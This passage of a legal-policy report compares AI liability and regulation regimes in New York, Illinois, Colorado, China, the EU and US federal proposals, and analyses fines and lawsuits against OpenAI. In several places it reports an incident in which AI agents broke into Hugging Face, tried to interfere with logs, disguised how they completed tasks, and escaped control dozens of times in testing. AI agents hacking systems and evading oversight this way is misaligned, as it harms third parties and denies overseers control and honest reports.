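New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law, and signed them in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's cap is $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls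 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out New York's one advantage, which is that its financial regulator has broad power to write further rules. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Illinois law starts on the same day. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first in the country to require annual independent audits. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on what it finds. Large developers also pay the scheme's running costs. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and the developer's own framework, not whether its models are safe.

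The reporting rules in California and Illinois have a gap. They require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which are mostly events that kill or injure someone or that realise a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in did neither. It would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is some evidence for this. Liu reports that the president of METR told the Senate the agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they completed their tasks. But a company could plausibly argue that the increase in catastrophic risk was not material, and not report the incident. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, notes that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

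### Colorado's rules on decisions

Colorado regulates uses of AI. Its 2024 law would have required reasonable care from both developers and deployers of high-risk systems, along with annual impact assessments. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

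The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. A bank that uses AI to score loans must tell applicants. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The applicant can then correct false data and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to change the result, though the bank has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The system's developer must give the bank instructions, known limitations and a description of the training data.

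In this law, "developer" usually means the company that sells the loan-scoring product. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model can often avoid being covered. The law excludes a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for such decisions, if its terms of use forbid them. It also excludes the maker of a component that another firm builds into a scoring system without the maker's actual knowledge. These exclusions make sense for a developer that cannot know what every customer is doing, but they also discourage it from finding out.

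The law divides blame in much the same way. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, a developer can be at fault for discrimination only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. The law also limits contracts in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for discrimination the other company committed, which makes it harder for a large software company to push the whole risk onto a small customer.

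### China's rules on public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, place most duties on whoever offers a service to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The provider is also responsible for the content the service generates, which must respect "core socialist values". A company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public falls outside these measures.

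Whether the Chinese measures apply depends on public access, whereas California's law depends on computation and revenue and Colorado's on the type of decision. The Chinese measures could cover a modest chatbot with millions of users but would not cover a closed experiment with a very dangerous model. This suits a government mainly concerned with what people read, but it does much less to address agents that escape from a laboratory.

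The table places each regime in one of the four cells from the start of this report, with its status on December 5, 2026.

| Law | Cell | What triggers it | What it demands | Cost of a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Regulation of developers | Offering a model in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk | Documentation, evaluation, risk reduction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
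| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regulation of downstream developers and deployers | A listed use or regulated product | Testing, human oversight, monitoring | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liability of developers and downstream developers | A defect that injures a person | Compensation | The victim's full loss | Starts December 9, 2026 |
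| California SB 53 | Regulation of developers | More than 10^26 calculations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A published framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Regulation of developers | As in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Regulation of developers | As in California | Much as in California, plus audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
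| Colorado | Regulation of deployers and makers of decision systems | Material influence on an important decision | Notices, explanations, human review | Up to $20,000 per violation | Starts January 1, 2027, unless delayed |
| China's Interim Measures | Regulation of public services | Offering generative AI to the public | Security assessment, registration, content control | Orders, suspension, penalties under other laws | In force |
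| American negligence and consumer law | Liability of developers and deployers | Carelessness that causes harm, or unfair practices | Compensation or a court order | Depends on the claim | In force, but largely untested on AI |

### The federal dispute over liability

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider it more effective than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. At the White House on September 29, 2026, the heads of AI companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, a new federal task force told developers to disclose and remedy incidents or face unspecified consequences.

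The administration is defending current liability law, which has the gaps that led Weil to propose strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use. Nobody has settled how developers and users should share responsibility either.

Some senators want to set developers' and users' liability by statute. Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced legislation that would hold both developers and operators of agents civilly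 and criminally liable for hacking.

Splitting liability this way follows the idea that each party should answer for what it controls. The legal standard matters as much as the split. Recklessness generally means that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that never looked for a flaw might be negligent without being reckless. Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, asked for strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Courts would then not have to decide what the developer knew, but the rule would not cover most cyberattacks that cause only financial loss.

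Other proposals would apply before any harm occurs. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Companies would have to justify their precautions before a disaster, whereas under negligence law a victim has to challenge them afterwards. A separate bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems.

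Democrats have also proposed plans for governing AI at the point of development and at the point of use. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and a framework by the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for addressing catastrophic risks. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

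The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has replied to the administration that liability and regulation are not alternatives. Shavell's argument for using both supports him. Schmitz's objection to Shavell's argument applies when all injurers have similar assets, but AI developers and the firms that modify their models do not.

### The suits against OpenAI

Several lawsuits now test how much existing law can do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages.

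LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), an account on a small news site, reports that the group hopes to answer the objection that the agents did the hacking by citing a state law in force since January. That law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

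This law matters for the whole supply chain because it removes the same defence from the developer, the downstream developer and the deployer. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, although the company apparently learned of the attack only after it had happened. Ohm warned the Senate about this difficulty with laws written for human hackers. LASST may also have to persuade the court that it is entitled to sue, because it is not the company that the agents hacked. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

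California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is in a stronger position, since a state can sue on the public's behalf. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws much older than AI. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets public officials stop a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects the whole community. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53.

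Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Bonta, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to hand over full details. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

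The nuisance claim could solve two problems with ordinary liability. The state doesn't need a victim who has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and a court could order OpenAI to change its practices before a worse accident. Such an order would work like a safety rule, but it would bind only one company and come from a court without a regulator's technical staff. The state also has to persuade the judge that OpenAI's experiments already interfere with the public's rights, although most of the harm it fears has not happened. *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, from the legal news service Law360, reports lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

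Four non-profits have tried to avoid binding only one company by suing five at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. California's unfair competition law lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property, which may be hard for the non-profits to show.

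OpenAI faces other public suits as the seller of a chatbot. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company separately on October 14, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled. Courts have much more experience with such claims than with claims about escaped agents.

### Fines beside the harm

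California's maximum fine of $1 million is a thousandth of the smallest property loss that its law counts as catastrophic, and a millionth of a $1 trillion disaster. That comparison looks damning, but it is not quite the right test. A fine for breaking a rule doesn't have to match the harm. It has to cost the company more, on average, than obeying the rule would, as in Shavell's example of restaurants and sprinklers. If c is the cost of compliance, F the fine and r the chance that the regulator catches a violation, the company complies when

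rF ≥ c.

Publishing a framework or filing a report might cost a large developer a few hundred thousand dollars. A $1 million fine could be enough to make the developer comply, provided the state catches most violations. But if a developer had promised a precaution that costs $100 million, it would save $99 million by skipping the precaution and paying one fine, even if the state were certain to find out.

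The table applies the formula to a hypothetical developer that has $100 billion in annual revenue and spent $1 billion on computing power to train its model. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to 10% of that computing cost, though only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

| Law | Largest first fine | Share of a $1 trillion loss | Chance of a fine needed to secure a $100 million precaution |
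|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | $1 million | 0.0001% | Impossible with one fine |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | 0.01% | 100% |
| EU AI Act | $3 billion | 0.3% | 3.3% |

A regulator could find several violations in one episode, and the developer's reputation and share price could also suffer. Still, it would take a hundred maximum fines for first violations under the state laws to equal the cost of one expensive precaution. The EU's fine is large enough to change how a rich developer behaves, if the Commission is willing to impose it. It would have less effect on a start-up with little revenue, which might not be able to pay even €15 million.

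Colorado's fines are much smaller than these, but they can add up faster because the state's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. A bank that failed to notify 1,000 loan applicants could in theory owe $20 million, twenty times California's maximum fine for one false statement about catastrophic risk by a frontier developer. In practice, the bank would usually have a chance to fix the problem first, because until 2030 the attorney general must give 60 days' notice where a cure is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

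### Whether disclosure sets a standard of care

In Shavell's model, the regulator sets the minimum level of care, but the three state laws on frontier developers leave that choice to the developer. The Illinois bill lists the topics a developer's framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights. It sets no maximum level of risk and does not prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

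A developer risks a fine if it breaks its own framework, and the less the framework promises, the lower that risk. Lawsuits already give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and fines add to it. Audits help only to the extent that a framework contains something definite to check.

Disclosure can still affect the standard of care indirectly. The Illinois bill leaves all other legal duties in place, so a developer cannot defend against a negligence claim by showing that it filed its reports. A court could compare several developers' frameworks and decide that reasonable care includes a precaution most of them take. But it would do so only after an accident. Victims also cannot sue under the Illinois or New York law itself, since both expressly rule this out, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

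American legislators have come close to a general standard of care three times. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models, and Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care before it took effect. The Senate is discussing a duty of care that would reverse that pattern. Until something like it passes, the EU is the only one of these jurisdictions that requires frontier developers to reduce catastrophic risks as well as describe how they manage them. New York's financial regulator could use its rulemaking power to narrow the gap with the EU.

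### Harms that fall outside every regime

If a start-up trains a model with less than 10^26 calculations, none of the three American state laws applies, no matter how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. If the start-up uses more than that but earns less than $500 million a year, it has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The EU can do somewhat better because the Commission may designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk, though it would first have to learn that the model was dangerous.

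Purely financial losses are another gap. The EU's directive doesn't cover them, and American negligence law usually doesn't either. If an agent shut down a payment network, a regulator might fine the developer, but the fine would go to the government, not to the shops that lost sales. The Hawley–Murphy bill might help victims of hacking, depending on which losses its final wording covers.

The new statutes also do little about harms that ordinary lawsuits cannot address, such as jointly caused market crashes and lost wages. Tax, labour or financial policy may suit these problems better than AI safety law.

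The frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all try to reduce the risk of the catastrophes that worry legislators most, but none requires developers to carry insurance or set money aside for victims. After a $1 trillion disaster, most of the loss would fall on the victims or on taxpayers.
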